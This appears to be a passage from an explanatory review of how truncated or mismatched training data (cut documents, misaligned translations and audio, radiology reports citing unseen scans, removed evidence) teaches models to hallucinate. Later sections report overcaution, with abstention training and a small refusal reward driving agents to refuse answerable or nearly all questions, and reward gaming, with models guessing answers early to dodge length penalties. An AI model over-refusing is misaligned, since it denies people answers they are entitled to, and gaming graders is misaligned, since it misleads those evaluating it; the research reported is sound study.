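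Fewer cuts went with better patches, but the number of cuts doesn't explain most of the improvement. Replacing the cut documents with padding hardly raised similarity. The biggest jump came from a change in how the software handled overlong documents, and the methods compared there all have a reported cutting rate of zero. The study also didn't count undefined names or other unsupported details, and an empty patch is a failure to answer rather than a made-up answer.

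The Qwen report describes a case much like the "config" example. When an AI agent works on a task, it calls tools such as a file editor or a search function. The record of its work usually defines these tools and the format for calling them only at the beginning. If the record is cut into pieces, the later pieces contain calls without the definitions, and the model learns to call tools that its input doesn't describe.

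In *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing*, Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining small models on news, financial or medical text and got mixed results from best-fit packing. All three main models predicted unseen text better with best-fit packing than with concatenation. After fine-tuning on eight classification tasks, however, each model did worse with best-fit packing on two to four of them. Classification gives models little chance to invent anything, so these tasks are a weak test of whether truncation causes hallucination.

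Yin and colleagues also ran a small test of whether models invent details. They added a description of a fictional conference to a set of news articles, trained models on the set in sequences of only 32 tokens, and asked each model to complete a sentence about when the conference would be held. The model trained with best-fit packing gave the right place in two of five completions and never gave the right date. The model trained with Yin and colleagues' own method, which lets consecutive pieces of a long document overlap, gave the right place in all five and the right date in three. Best-fit packing still has to cut documents longer than a sequence, and an overlap can keep related details together. The test covered only one fictional event, with five completions per model.

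### What developers do now

Practice in 2025 and 2026 varies by stage of training. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model pretrained without best-fit packing because its developers considered random truncation useful data augmentation. This makes some sense, since users often paste in text that starts halfway through. For later training on reasoning and whole code repositories, they switched to best-fit packing to avoid cutting the material, because in both cases later text depends heavily on earlier text.

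Packing matters most when developers extend a model to handle long inputs. In tests for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model extended from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, document packing raised scores on long inputs, and the pipeline also masked unrelated documents. *PRISM* (2026) describes best-fit packing at the same stage, with an option to split documents over the limit into overlapping pieces.

Concatenation is also still used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that masks unrelated documents and shuffles the pieces. Masking stops the model from confusing one document with another, but it can't restore a definition that a cut has moved to a different sequence.

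### Length limits in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a cut can separate a target from its evidence directly, because each example has a prompt and an answer. The effect depends on which part the software removes. If it cuts from the end, it may keep all of a long article but remove the last words of the summary that follows. The model might then learn to stop in mid-sentence, but the article still supports the words that remain. If the software shortens the article to make room for the whole summary, it creates the earthquake pair, in which the summary has lost its evidence.

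Fine-tuning libraries have default length limits that developers may never notice. In 2025, the standard trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library removed everything after an example's first 1,024 tokens unless the developer changed the setting. LLaMA-Factory, another widely used library, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens. When the prompt was long and the answer short, it cut the end of the prompt and kept the answer. Defaults like these change between versions, so a developer needs to check the installed version.

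Splitting long conversations causes a similar problem. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in the first message. Twenty messages later, the assistant recommends a dish and adds, "This is safe with your peanut allergy." If the software splits the conversation in the middle and treats the second half as a separate example, nothing before that reply mentions an allergy. The model learns to state health information the user never gave it, or to respond as usual when a request refers to a message it can't see. Cutting off the end of the conversation instead would lose some training material but leave every remaining reply with its context.

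*K2-V2* (2025), which introduces an open model unrelated to Kimi K2, describes splitting a conversation as harmful to fine-tuning. To avoid splitting, the team combined conversations only when they fit whole and skipped any that exceeded the limit. The drawback is that the model never trains on the longest conversations.

Experiments on packing in fine-tuning don't isolate the effect of cutting examples. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found mixed effects on reasoning and coding tests when LLaMA-Factory packed together only short examples. It suggests that another team saw a drop in performance because that team's software split long examples into several parts. In *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a mathematics model did better without packing, so the developers used packing for only the first two of three passes over the data.

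Some developers cut the middle of an example on purpose. The worked reasoning in a training example can run to tens of thousands of tokens, too many for the short sequences used early in training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes trimming the reasoning but keeping the final answer, then restoring more of the reasoning as the sequences grow from about 4,000 tokens to 131,000. The answer may still follow from the question, but some of the steps that lead to it are missing. The developers found no failure specific to truncation in their later tests. It may have helped that the most severe trimming came first, so later training on nearly complete reasoning could correct its effects.

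### Penalties for unfinished answers

Reinforcement learning has no fixed target text. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers still limit how much the model can write. If it reaches the limit halfway through a correct proof, the grader finds no final answer and usually gives a score of zero. Training then makes that correct reasoning less likely.

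A model can avoid the penalty by reasoning more concisely, which is what developers want, or by stating an answer before it has finished the work. A grader that checks only the final answer will reward an early guess whenever it is right. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves unfinished answers out of the updates, which made training more stable. It also describes a gentler penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit. The tests measured accuracy on mathematics problems, so they don't show whether the harsher penalty leads models to state more unsupported conclusions.

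### Translations of the wrong sentence

In translation and speech recognition datasets, a cut in the wrong place can pair an input with the translation or transcript of a different one. Translation datasets often come from matching the sentences of two web pages. If the software wrongly splits one sentence in two on one page, every later pair can be off by one.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) deliberately added 21,000 mismatched pairs, in four patterns, to 160,000 correct German–English pairs. They scored each model with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also checked each model's translations of 21 separate sentences by hand.

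| Wrong pairs added | BLEU on the ordinary test | Translations of the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | no hallucinations |
| Different German sentences, each with a different English one | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| Different German sentences that share 21 English ones | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 copied from training |
| 21 German sentences, each with 1,000 different English ones | 34.03 | 16 with endlessly repeated phrases |
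| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | the 21 wrong translations, word for word |

About one training pair in nine was wrong, but BLEU hardly changed, and three of the four damaged models scored slightly higher than the undamaged one. The damage was obvious on the 21 sentences. For example, the third model in the table translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this."

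The second and third models were not trained on the 21 German sentences, but they were trained on wrong pairs whose German sentences came from the same large collection. The correct pairs and the ordinary test came from a different collection. The most likely explanation is that the models learned to tell the two kinds of text apart and translated faithfully only the kind that had correct translations in training. A test set drawn from the clean part of the data can't reveal this. The numbers are small, though, and they changed with the direction of translation. From English to German, the same two patterns led to only three and two hallucinations.

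Repeated translations did the most lasting harm. Developers often use one translation model to produce training data for another, for example by translating a million English sentences into German and training the next model on the results. Raunak and colleagues did this with their damaged models and used software to count likely hallucinations. The model that had trained on 21 repeated translations produced 7,280 of them. The count was three when the English sentences had been repeated instead, each paired with many different German ones. The software checked only the 1% of translations least similar to their source and was poor at detecting repeated phrases, so the counts are more useful for comparing models than as totals.

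### Audio paired with the wrong words

Speech recognition systems train on short clips with transcripts, which developers often make by cutting up long recordings. Suppose a speaker says "The meeting is on Monday. Bring your passport." and the text is correctly cut after "Monday", but the audio is cut just before it. The first clip's transcript then includes a word that isn't in its audio, which teaches the model to add words. The second clip's audio begins with "Monday" but its transcript doesn't, which teaches the model to skip words.

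Developers who use public collections have many chances to make this mistake. *MOSEL* (Gaido, Papi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed openly licensed speech in European languages and found about 506,000 hours with transcripts, 87% of it from YouTube videos. Some of these videos had no speech, and the transcripts were often inaccurate. Each transcript was also a single block of text for the entire video, so anyone who trains on this data has to work out which words belong to which seconds of audio.

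Speech recognisers are usually judged by word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Gaido and colleagues used an existing recogniser to transcribe Maltese recordings, then trained new models on the results. When they removed recordings in other languages and transcripts with hallucinations before training, the word error rate fell from 39.4% to 23.8%. This shows how much bad transcripts can harm a model, although it doesn't separate the effect of wrong boundaries from that of other faults.

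Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the translation experiment with speech recognition. They used about 360 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech dataset and added mismatched clips in the same four patterns, which made up about 8% or 16% of the data. The error rates below are for the models trained with 8% mismatched clips.

| Mismatched clips added | Clear speech | Harder speech |
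|---|---|---|
| None | 7.27% | 15.65% |
| Repeated audio, different transcripts | 6.99% | 17.61% |
| Different audio, different transcripts | 8.47% | 19.80% |
| Repeated audio, repeated transcripts | 10.71% | 21.34% |
| Different audio, repeated transcripts | 16.78% | 38.69% |

Only the last pattern caused a large increase in hallucinations, because that model often copied one of the repeated transcripts instead of transcribing what the speaker had said. Hallucinations made up about 8% of its output, compared with 1% to 2% for the others.

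When both the audio and the transcripts were different each time, the effect was harder to notice. The error rate on clear speech rose by 1.2 percentage points, but the model could just as well have become slightly worse at telling similar sounds apart. Frieske and Shi then added a second of random noise to the start of each test clip. This model produced fluent sentences unrelated to the recording more often than before, and the increase was larger than in the other models. Most of these sentences were not copies of training transcripts.

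Word error rate counts a misheard "sky" and an invented "sky" equally, so a developer can't use it to tell which fault a model has. Frieske and Shi go slightly further and conclude that it can't distinguish a model that hallucinates from one that doesn't. But in their figures the rate did rise for the hallucinating model, by more than four points on harder speech, so a developer would have had some sign of a problem.

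### What Whisper's inventions reveal about its training

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, is known for transcribing words that nobody said. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested its large-v3 version on 301,317 clips without speech, such as animal sounds, machinery and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Some outputs credited the volunteers who had subtitled a video.

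Barański and colleagues take such phrases as a sign that Whisper trained on video transcripts. This explanation fits the mechanism of mismatched pairs well. Many videos end with music while the subtitles still show a farewell or a credit, so a clip of the ending would pair wordless audio with text. The subtitle credits are the best evidence, because people write them but rarely say them aloud, so a model is unlikely to have learned them from accurate transcripts.

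However, the experiment doesn't establish that mismatched clips caused most of the inventions. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, and nobody in this study retrained the model without the suspect clips. "Thank you" is also common in real speech, so a model trained only on correct pairs might produce it when the audio didn't indicate which words to write. Clip length also affected the output. In a smaller test with 200 sounds, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips, and the same sound often led to different words at different lengths. Whisper wouldn't produce that pattern if it had simply learned to match certain sounds with certain phrases.

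Developers can prevent most of these errors without knowing their cause. When Barański and colleagues added noises to correctly transcribed speech, Whisper inserted so many words that its word error rate rose above 100%. The rate fell to 8.0% when a separate program first removed the parts without speech.

Other recognisers don't necessarily fail in the same way. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two Nvidia models whose design differs from Whisper's. They disabled parts of each network to see when its output would stop reflecting the audio. Without the last stage of audio processing, the models wrote garbled fragments or repeated themselves. An automatic judge classified 354 outputs across all the interventions and found no fluent inventions. So losing the audio doesn't make every recogniser write a plausible sentence. Whisper may do so because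 of its training data, its design or both. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the mismatched clips, as Frieske and Shi did on a much smaller scale.

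## Reports, summaries and answers trained without their evidence

Researchers outside OpenAI can't retrain Whisper without its suspect clips, but medical researchers have run that kind of experiment on chest X-rays. Radiologists' reports often contain statements that a single X-ray can't support. Three groups changed the training data in different ways to deal with these statements, then examined the retrained models' output.

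A radiologist usually has the patient's previous X-rays at hand and compares the new one with them, reporting that the heart is "unchanged" or that the fluid around a lung has decreased. Many datasets drop this context by pairing the report with the current image alone. A model trained on these pairs learns to call a patient's condition stable without having seen how it was before. A doctor who trusts the word "stable" may not follow up a shadow that is new.

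### How many reports make comparisons

In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest images from 227,835 examinations. They chose 18 keywords that usually signal a comparison and found at least one of them in 76.3% of the reports. The most common were "change" (46.2%), "unchanged" (28.5%), "prior" (24.8%) and "stable" (19.0%).

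The total overstates the number of comparisons. "Increased" can mean more than normal, and "bony change" and "emphysematous change" describe what the current image shows, so Ramesh and colleagues asked a physician which uses of "change" referred to an earlier scan. But "unchanged" nearly always refers to an earlier scan, so the fault probably affects at least a quarter of the reports.

Models trained on this data learn to do the same. Ramesh and colleagues show sample reports from three existing systems. One report calls the contours of the chest "unchanged", although the system had only one image.

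### Deleting the comparisons

Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a network, RadTex, to write reports from MIMIC-CXR images. A keyword search found references to earlier examinations in 43.0% of the reports it wrote. When the researchers deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" (which catches "compared" and "comparison") and retrained the network, invented references fell by 99.8%. On the 5,159 test images, that would be a drop from about 2,200 reports to four or five.

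The deletion also lowered the clinical F1 score by 4.0%. This score uses software to list the conditions mentioned in the generated report and in the radiologist's, then combines the precision and recall of the first list measured against the second. The score probably fell because many of the deleted sentences contained findings as well as comparisons. One MIMIC-CXR report mentions pneumonia only in a sentence that begins by comparing the image with an earlier one. Deleting that sentence removes pneumonia from the target, although the image still shows it. The network then learns to leave findings out, as Rogulsky and colleagues' extraction models missed facts after training on incomplete targets.

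The part of the network that reads images improved slightly. Quigley and colleagues tested how well it recognised nine conditions, using a score where guessing gets 50 and perfect sorting gets 100. It scored 79.3 after training on the cleaned reports and 78.7 after training on the originals.

The 99.8% figure overstates the success, because the same keyword search selected the sentences to delete and measured the result. A sample report from the final version of RadTex describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" collection of fluid. Both phrases imply an earlier scan, but neither contains any of the keywords. The experiment shows that a network almost stops using a phrase once its training targets no longer contain it, as the formula for the best predictor implies. RadTex still made comparisons in other words, which were not counted.

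### Rewriting the reports

Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons and keep the findings. In their first method, a classifier flagged sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In their second, a smaller model marked each word as "keep" or "remove". They developed both methods on 103 reports they had edited by hand.

Both methods correctly edited a sentence about large effusions (fluid around the lungs) that had "decreased since previous", keeping the effusions and dropping the decrease. Both made mistakes on other sentences in the same report. GPT-3 left in a statement that the radiologist had made a comparison with a prior study, and the word remover produced the ungrammatical "congestive heart failure vascular cephalization". The word remover was more accurate overall and cheaper. Rewriting the whole collection with GPT-3 would have cost an estimated $16,560, or $92,000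 without the classifier. Ramesh and colleagues therefore used the word remover for the full dataset, which means their main experiment tests careful deletion more than rewriting.

Some comparisons can't just be deleted. Removing "stable" from "heart size is stable" leaves no finding. Ramesh and colleagues told the radiologist and two medical students who edited their test reports to replace such a phrase with a description of the heart's current state. Software that reads only the text can't determine whether the heart is normal or enlarged, and if it inserts the wrong description, it creates a new mismatched pair.

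They then retrained CXR-RePaiR, a system that assembles reports from existing sentences, on the cleaned data. They say this nearly eliminated the invented comparisons. The system's reports also became slightly more similar to the edited test reports on all three measures. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the best score rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351. Part of this gain was automatic, because the test reports had lost their comparisons too, so any system that stopped making comparisons would resemble them more.

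### Giving the model the earlier scans

In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the comparisons in the target reports and gave the model the evidence for them. They combined MIMIC-CXR with a second collection and added the reason for each examination, the imaging technique, other views of the chest, and the patient's earlier scans and reports where available. They fine-tuned one copy of MedGemma-4B, a medical model, on this data and another copy on single images.

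Both copies then wrote reports from test images without added context, so any comparison they made was invented. Kang and colleagues counted the reports that contained at least one of 33 words or phrases, such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". Radiologists divide a report into findings, which describe the image, and an impression, which gives the conclusions.

| Part of the report | Trained on single images | Trained with context |
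|---|---|---|
| Findings | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) |
| Impression | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) |

Providing context during training can help even if the model has none when it is used. If some training examples include earlier scans and others don't, the model can learn to make comparisons only when it has an earlier scan.

Unlike deletion, this method had little effect on accuracy in the test without context. On the main test set, the clinical score went from 40.2 to 40.6 for findings and from 52.7 to 51.6 for impressions. When tested with context, the context-trained copy scored 43.4 and 57.1, so it can still make the comparisons doctors want, which a model trained on cleaned reports can't.

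More than half of the suspect impressions remained, probably for several reasons. Many patients have no earlier scans in the collections, but their reports can still refer to scans that the radiologist saw, so these pairs stayed mismatched. Kang and colleagues also used at most two earlier examinations per patient and at most three images for MedGemma, which left comparisons with older scans without their evidence. MedGemma may also have learned the habit in its original medical training, and one pass over the new data would not necessarily undo it.

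Some of the remaining cases may not be comparisons, because the list includes ambiguous words such as "recent", "developing" and "increased". The list also misses some real comparisons. "Remain" and "again" are among Ramesh and colleagues' keywords but not Kang and colleagues', so "heart size remains mildly enlarged" would count as free of comparisons. A radiologist would have to read a sample of the reports to measure these errors. Quigley and colleagues' 43.0% and Kang and colleagues' 43.8% are not comparable, because they are based on different word lists.

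| Change to the training data | Invented comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sentences with "prior" or "compar" | down 99.8%, from 43.0% of reports | clinical F1 down 4.0% |
| Remove the comparing words | described as nearly eliminated | slightly closer to edited reports |
| Add earlier scans and other context | down from 43.8% to 25.8% of impressions and from 22.9% to 10.7% of findings | little change without context, better with it |

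### Summaries by journalists who knew more

In the X-ray datasets, the missing evidence once existed as a file that a developer could add. In XSum, a dataset of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as summaries, often only the journalist knew the missing evidence. To measure how common this is, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators check the journalists' summaries of 500 articles and summaries of the same articles by four models trained on XSum. They counted a summary as unfaithful if all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported.

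| Author of the summary | Adds details | Misrepresents the article | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Model that can copy words from the article | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional model | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |

The models added details about as often as the journalists, or somewhat less, as we would expect if they had learned to do so from their targets. But they misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists, which the targets can't explain. Maynez and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' poor understanding of the article.

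Pretraining slightly increased the share of added details that were true. Annotators judged 6.6% of the pretrained transformer's additions to be true, compared with 2.2% for the model that copies words. A model trained on more text is more likely to have learned the missing fact, although all of these models had learned far less than current ones.

Li and colleagues cite later work in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities in summaries were true. This differs from Maynez and colleagues' result partly because their annotators judged whole summaries. A summary with a correct year and a wrong name counted as false, although the year would have counted as true if judged separately.

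A team that scores its models against the journalists' summaries may also prefer less faithful models. Maynez and colleagues used separate software to choose whichever of four models' summaries the article best supported. The share of faithful summaries rose from the pretrained transformer's 26.9% to 31.5%, but the overlap with the journalists' wording fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the other three models' summaries had less overlap.

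None of this proves that the targets caused the additions, because Maynez and colleagues did not train the same models on supported summaries for comparison. Quigley and colleagues did make that kind of comparison with X-ray reports.

### Whether models make the fault worse

A model that only reproduced its training data would make unsupported statements as often as the people who wrote the targets. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, using three collections of conversations. The speakers received a short text, such as a Wikipedia extract, and chatted about its topic. Many ignored the text and talked about what they already knew or felt.

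Two linguists checked 200 responses from each collection, then 200 from each of three models fine-tuned on that collection. The table shows the share of responses that contained anything the text did not support.

| Author of the responses | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
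| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

This definition of "unsupported" is broad. More than half of the unsupported responses by people expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. People normally say things like "I love that film" in a chat, but if a model learns from such remarks to claim that it saw the film with its sister, it is inventing an experience.

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the fault, and their evidence for GPT-2 is good. With samples of 200, chance could easily move a figure by about seven percentage points, and GPT-2's increases were all about twice that or more. DoHA, which processes the text and the conversation separately, clearly amplified the fault only on TopicalChat. CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with special tokens that steer it towards supported statements, matched the people on two collections and did much better than they did on the third.

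That improvement had a drawback. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 42.0% of CTRL's responses were supported but didn't fit the conversation, usually because they copied long stretches of the text. Only 19.5% were both supported and suitable, compared with 24.1% of the human responses.

The formula for the best predictor doesn't explain why GPT-2 exceeded the rate in its training data. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes but did not test them. One is that a model's early mistakes become part of its input and lead to more. They also suspect that the most probable response is often correct, and that choosing words by random sampling leads the model away from it.

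The models may instead have produced unsupported responses more often than these appeared in the training data, because they sampled only from the most probable words, up to a combined probability of 60%. If most training responses are unsupported, ignoring less probable words could make such responses even more common, just as always choosing the most probable day produced "Monday" for every earthquake. Researchers could settle this by sampling from the same models with different limits. In XSum, the models' overall rate was at most a few points above the journalists', so amplification isn't inevitable.

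### Removing the passage but keeping the answer

Developers of question-answering systems sometimes remove evidence on purpose. Suppose a training example contains the earthquake article, the question "On what day did the earthquake strike?" and the answer "Monday". If a developer removes the sentence that gives the day but keeps the answer, the model has to recall the day or guess it. Changing the answer to "The article does not say" teaches the model to check whether the article contains the day.

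In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on the same 29,000 or so instructions and responses, once with relevant passages and once without any. They then gave all the models passages and tested them on 11 sets of questions. In one set, the passages contradict what a model is likely to have learned in training.

| Base model | All 11 sets, trained without passages | All 11 sets, trained with passages | Contradicting passages, trained without | Contradicting passages, trained with |
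|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Training without passages made the models worse at using passages when they had them. Lee and colleagues also looked at attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the next word. In the Llama 3.1 model trained with passages, the passage received the most attention for 60.6% of the words the model wrote. In the model trained without them, the figure was 23.6%, and more attention went to the model's own earlier words.

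The effect also appeared with pictures. When the researchers added image processing to the models, those trained with text passages mentioned slightly fewer objects that weren't in the picture. For Llama 2, the share of mentioned objects that weren't there fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

But the models trained without passages did better on questions that came without a passage. When Lee and colleagues trained models on false facts that contradicted what the models had already learned, those trained without supporting passages memorised more of the false facts and forgot more of the true ones. So when the input doesn't contain the evidence, training stores more of the answer in the model's parameters, which is useful for teaching facts but harmful if the target is wrong.

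Mixing the two kinds of examples gave a compromise, and a mix of about half and half gave the best balance. Training two separate models and choosing between them based on whether the input included a passage worked slightly better, with an average accuracy of 56.7% against 55.6%. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, so the results don't show which training makes a model more willing to say it doesn't know.

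Their examples without passages were ordinary recall questions, and nothing in the input suggested that a passage contained the answer. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) creates a more questionable kind of pair. It trains models to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's files. Each training question comes with several documents, usually one that contains the answer and others that are distractors. For some questions, the developers replace the useful document with another distractor but leave the target unchanged, to make the model memorise the answer.

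The target also includes reasoning that quotes the useful document word for word. In one example, the question is which city a hotel company has its head office in, and the target quotes a sentence that places it in Delhi. When the document is missing, the model learns to present a quotation from memory as if it came from the documents it was given. Even if the answer is right, the stated source is false. When the document is missing, a developer could remove the quotation from the target and keep "Delhi", which would still teach the fact.

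Zhang and colleagues found that removing the useful document from some training questions could improve accuracy. The best share of questions to leave intact was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, so removal didn't help on one of the three. Their test always included the useful document, so it can't show whether the model makes up quotations when a search returns only irrelevant documents, which is when this training is most likely to do harm.

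### Changing the answer to "not stated"

Training a model to abstain requires questions that have no answer and are hard to recognise by their style. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 such questions to the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. Every passage in the original version contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most relevant, without checking that it answered the question.

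The researchers paid people to write relevant-sounding questions that a given passage didn't answer. The passage also had to contain a tempting wrong answer. One passage mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. About half of the wrong answers systems gave to these questions were the tempting ones.

Software can produce unanswerable questions with less human effort, by pairing a question with another passage from the same article or by changing a word in the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same systems on each kind. The best system scored 83.0 with the swapped passages and 89.6 with the changed words, but only 67.6 with the questions that people wrote. Current models are much better at reading comprehension, but the result is still relevant to training data because a model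 can learn to abstain by detecting an obvious giveaway in the unanswerable examples, such as a passage on a slightly different topic.

The new targets can also be wrong. In a sample of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions, seven could be answered from the passage. Training on such a pair teaches a model to say that evidence is missing when it is there. A developer who deletes the sentence containing the answer can make the same mistake if another sentence repeats the answer.

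Recent systems use the same idea with retrieval, where software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the input. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a question-answering model for banks. In 22% of its training data (17,795 examples), the retrieved text is on the right topic but doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the target answer is "I don't know".

That target is too strict for a system that may also use its own knowledge. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adds helpful or unhelpful passages to questions and chooses the target according to what the model knows. If the model can answer despite an unhelpful passage, the target can be the answer, and otherwise it is a refusal. *GRACE* (2026) offers a middle course, in which the model gives a tentative answer and warns that the documents do not support it, so the reader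 still gets a useful guess.

### Refusing too often

A model trained to abstain may also refuse questions it could have answered. The formula for the best predictor shows why. Suppose a model looks at a passage and judges correctly 80% of the time whether it contains the answer. If 22% of the training questions are unanswerable, a judgement of "no answer here" is right only about half the time:

(0.22 × 0.8) / (0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.2) ≈ 0.53

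The ideal model therefore refuses in only 53% of these cases. When it classifies the answer as present, it still refuses 7% of the time. The table shows the overall result and how it changes if the developer adds more unanswerable questions or the model classifies more accurately.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Correct judgements | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
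|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 80% | 44% | 16% |
| 50% | 80% | 68% | 32% |
| 22% | 95% | 80% | 6% |

More unanswerable examples make the model refuse more of everything. Only better judgement increases the correct refusals and reduces the wrong ones.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems with retrieval, found this kind of trade-off in real models. Fine-tuning for abstention made all three models tested refuse more unanswerable questions and attempt fewer answerable ones. Two of them had learned to answer only from the retrieved documents, and their answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% and from 57.9% to 24.5% compared with the models they started from. The comparison puts these two at a disadvantage, because the benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which they had been trained not to use.

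Reinforcement learning can produce more extreme results, because the model can learn whichever behaviour earns the most reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports experiments with search agents, which are models that look for an answer over several searches. Fine-tuning on examples with refusals left the refusal rate at about 10% to 13%. Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning raised it to 52.2% when training started from scratch, but when it started from a fine-tuned model, the agent kept answering questions that had no answer.

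The researchers also tried a fixed reward for refusing. A reward of only 0.05 led an agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time, probably because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same question. An untrained agent often gets every answer wrong, so a refusal scores highest in the group and training makes refusals more likely. The agent then answers less often and has less chance to discover that a correct answer earns a higher reward.

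### Problems with a missing premise

Training on mathematical problems can easily produce the same fault. If a problem gives the distance a train travels but not its speed, nobody can work out how long the journey takes. Developers train reasoning models mostly on problems that have a solution, because they need a correct answer to check against. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) argues that this teaches models to finish every problem with an answer, even when a premise is missing.

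Such a training set can teach a model always to answer, even if every pair is correctly matched, because it contains no examples where abstaining is correct. An audit of individual pairs could therefore pass every one and miss the problem.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested leading models on questions that lacked essential information, and they abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of them. Reinforcement learning made a model better at noticing missing information and at abstaining, but the model still often answered even when it had noticed the problem.

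Several groups have added unanswerable problems to the training data. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) mixes them with ordinary mathematics problems and tests whether the model also learns to write "I don't know" on other tasks. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to say which information is missing instead of refusing vaguely. This model was the third in DeclineCraft's comparison, where its answer accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 44.9%. It had trained without retrieved documents and used its own prompt, so the smaller loss doesn't prove that naming the missing information is the better method.

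Such training may not carry over to new subjects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention generalises poorly across domains and that further fine-tuning can erode it. The paper traces abstention to individual training examples and compares deleting them, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses. Dai and colleagues prove that only rewriting can teach a refusal that the data doesn't already contain.

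AbstentionOPSD builds on the observation that a model often abstains correctly once the prompt reminds it that it may. The method uses the reminded model as a teacher and trains the same model to abstain correctly without the reminder, using a single unlabelled problem. Unlike a worked solution shown to the teacher, the reminder contains no facts about the problem, so the student has all the evidence the teacher has.

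## Reasoning copied from a teacher that saw the answer

Developers have many mathematics problems with known answers but far fewer with step-by-step reasoning. They can produce the missing reasoning by showing a model the answer, having it write or score reasoning, and training a student model on the result without the answer in its prompt.

This fault is subtler than the one in the X-ray reports because every statement in the target can be supported. A single X-ray can't support the word "unchanged", but a correct line of algebra follows from the problem no matter who wrote it. The teacher's choice of steps and its confidence in taking them came from the solution, so a student trained on this reasoning learns to write as if it had been given the answer.

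### From STaR to context distillation

An early version of the recipe is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works in rounds:

1. The model tries each problem, writing out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Software keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer.
3. For each failed problem, software adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes new reasoning that leads to it. This step is called rationalisation.
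4. Software deletes the hint and adds the new reasoning to the training set, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
5. Developers fine-tune the model on the collected reasoning and start the next round.

Rationalisation lets a model learn from problems it can't yet solve. But once the hint is removed, the training set contains reasoning written backwards from an answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe a mismatch between teacher and student. The teacher samples from P(R | Q, A), where Q is the question, A is the answer and R is the reasoning, but the student has to sample from P(R | Q). They argue that students pick up a linear, confident style that doesn't explore alternatives and fails when the answer is unknown.

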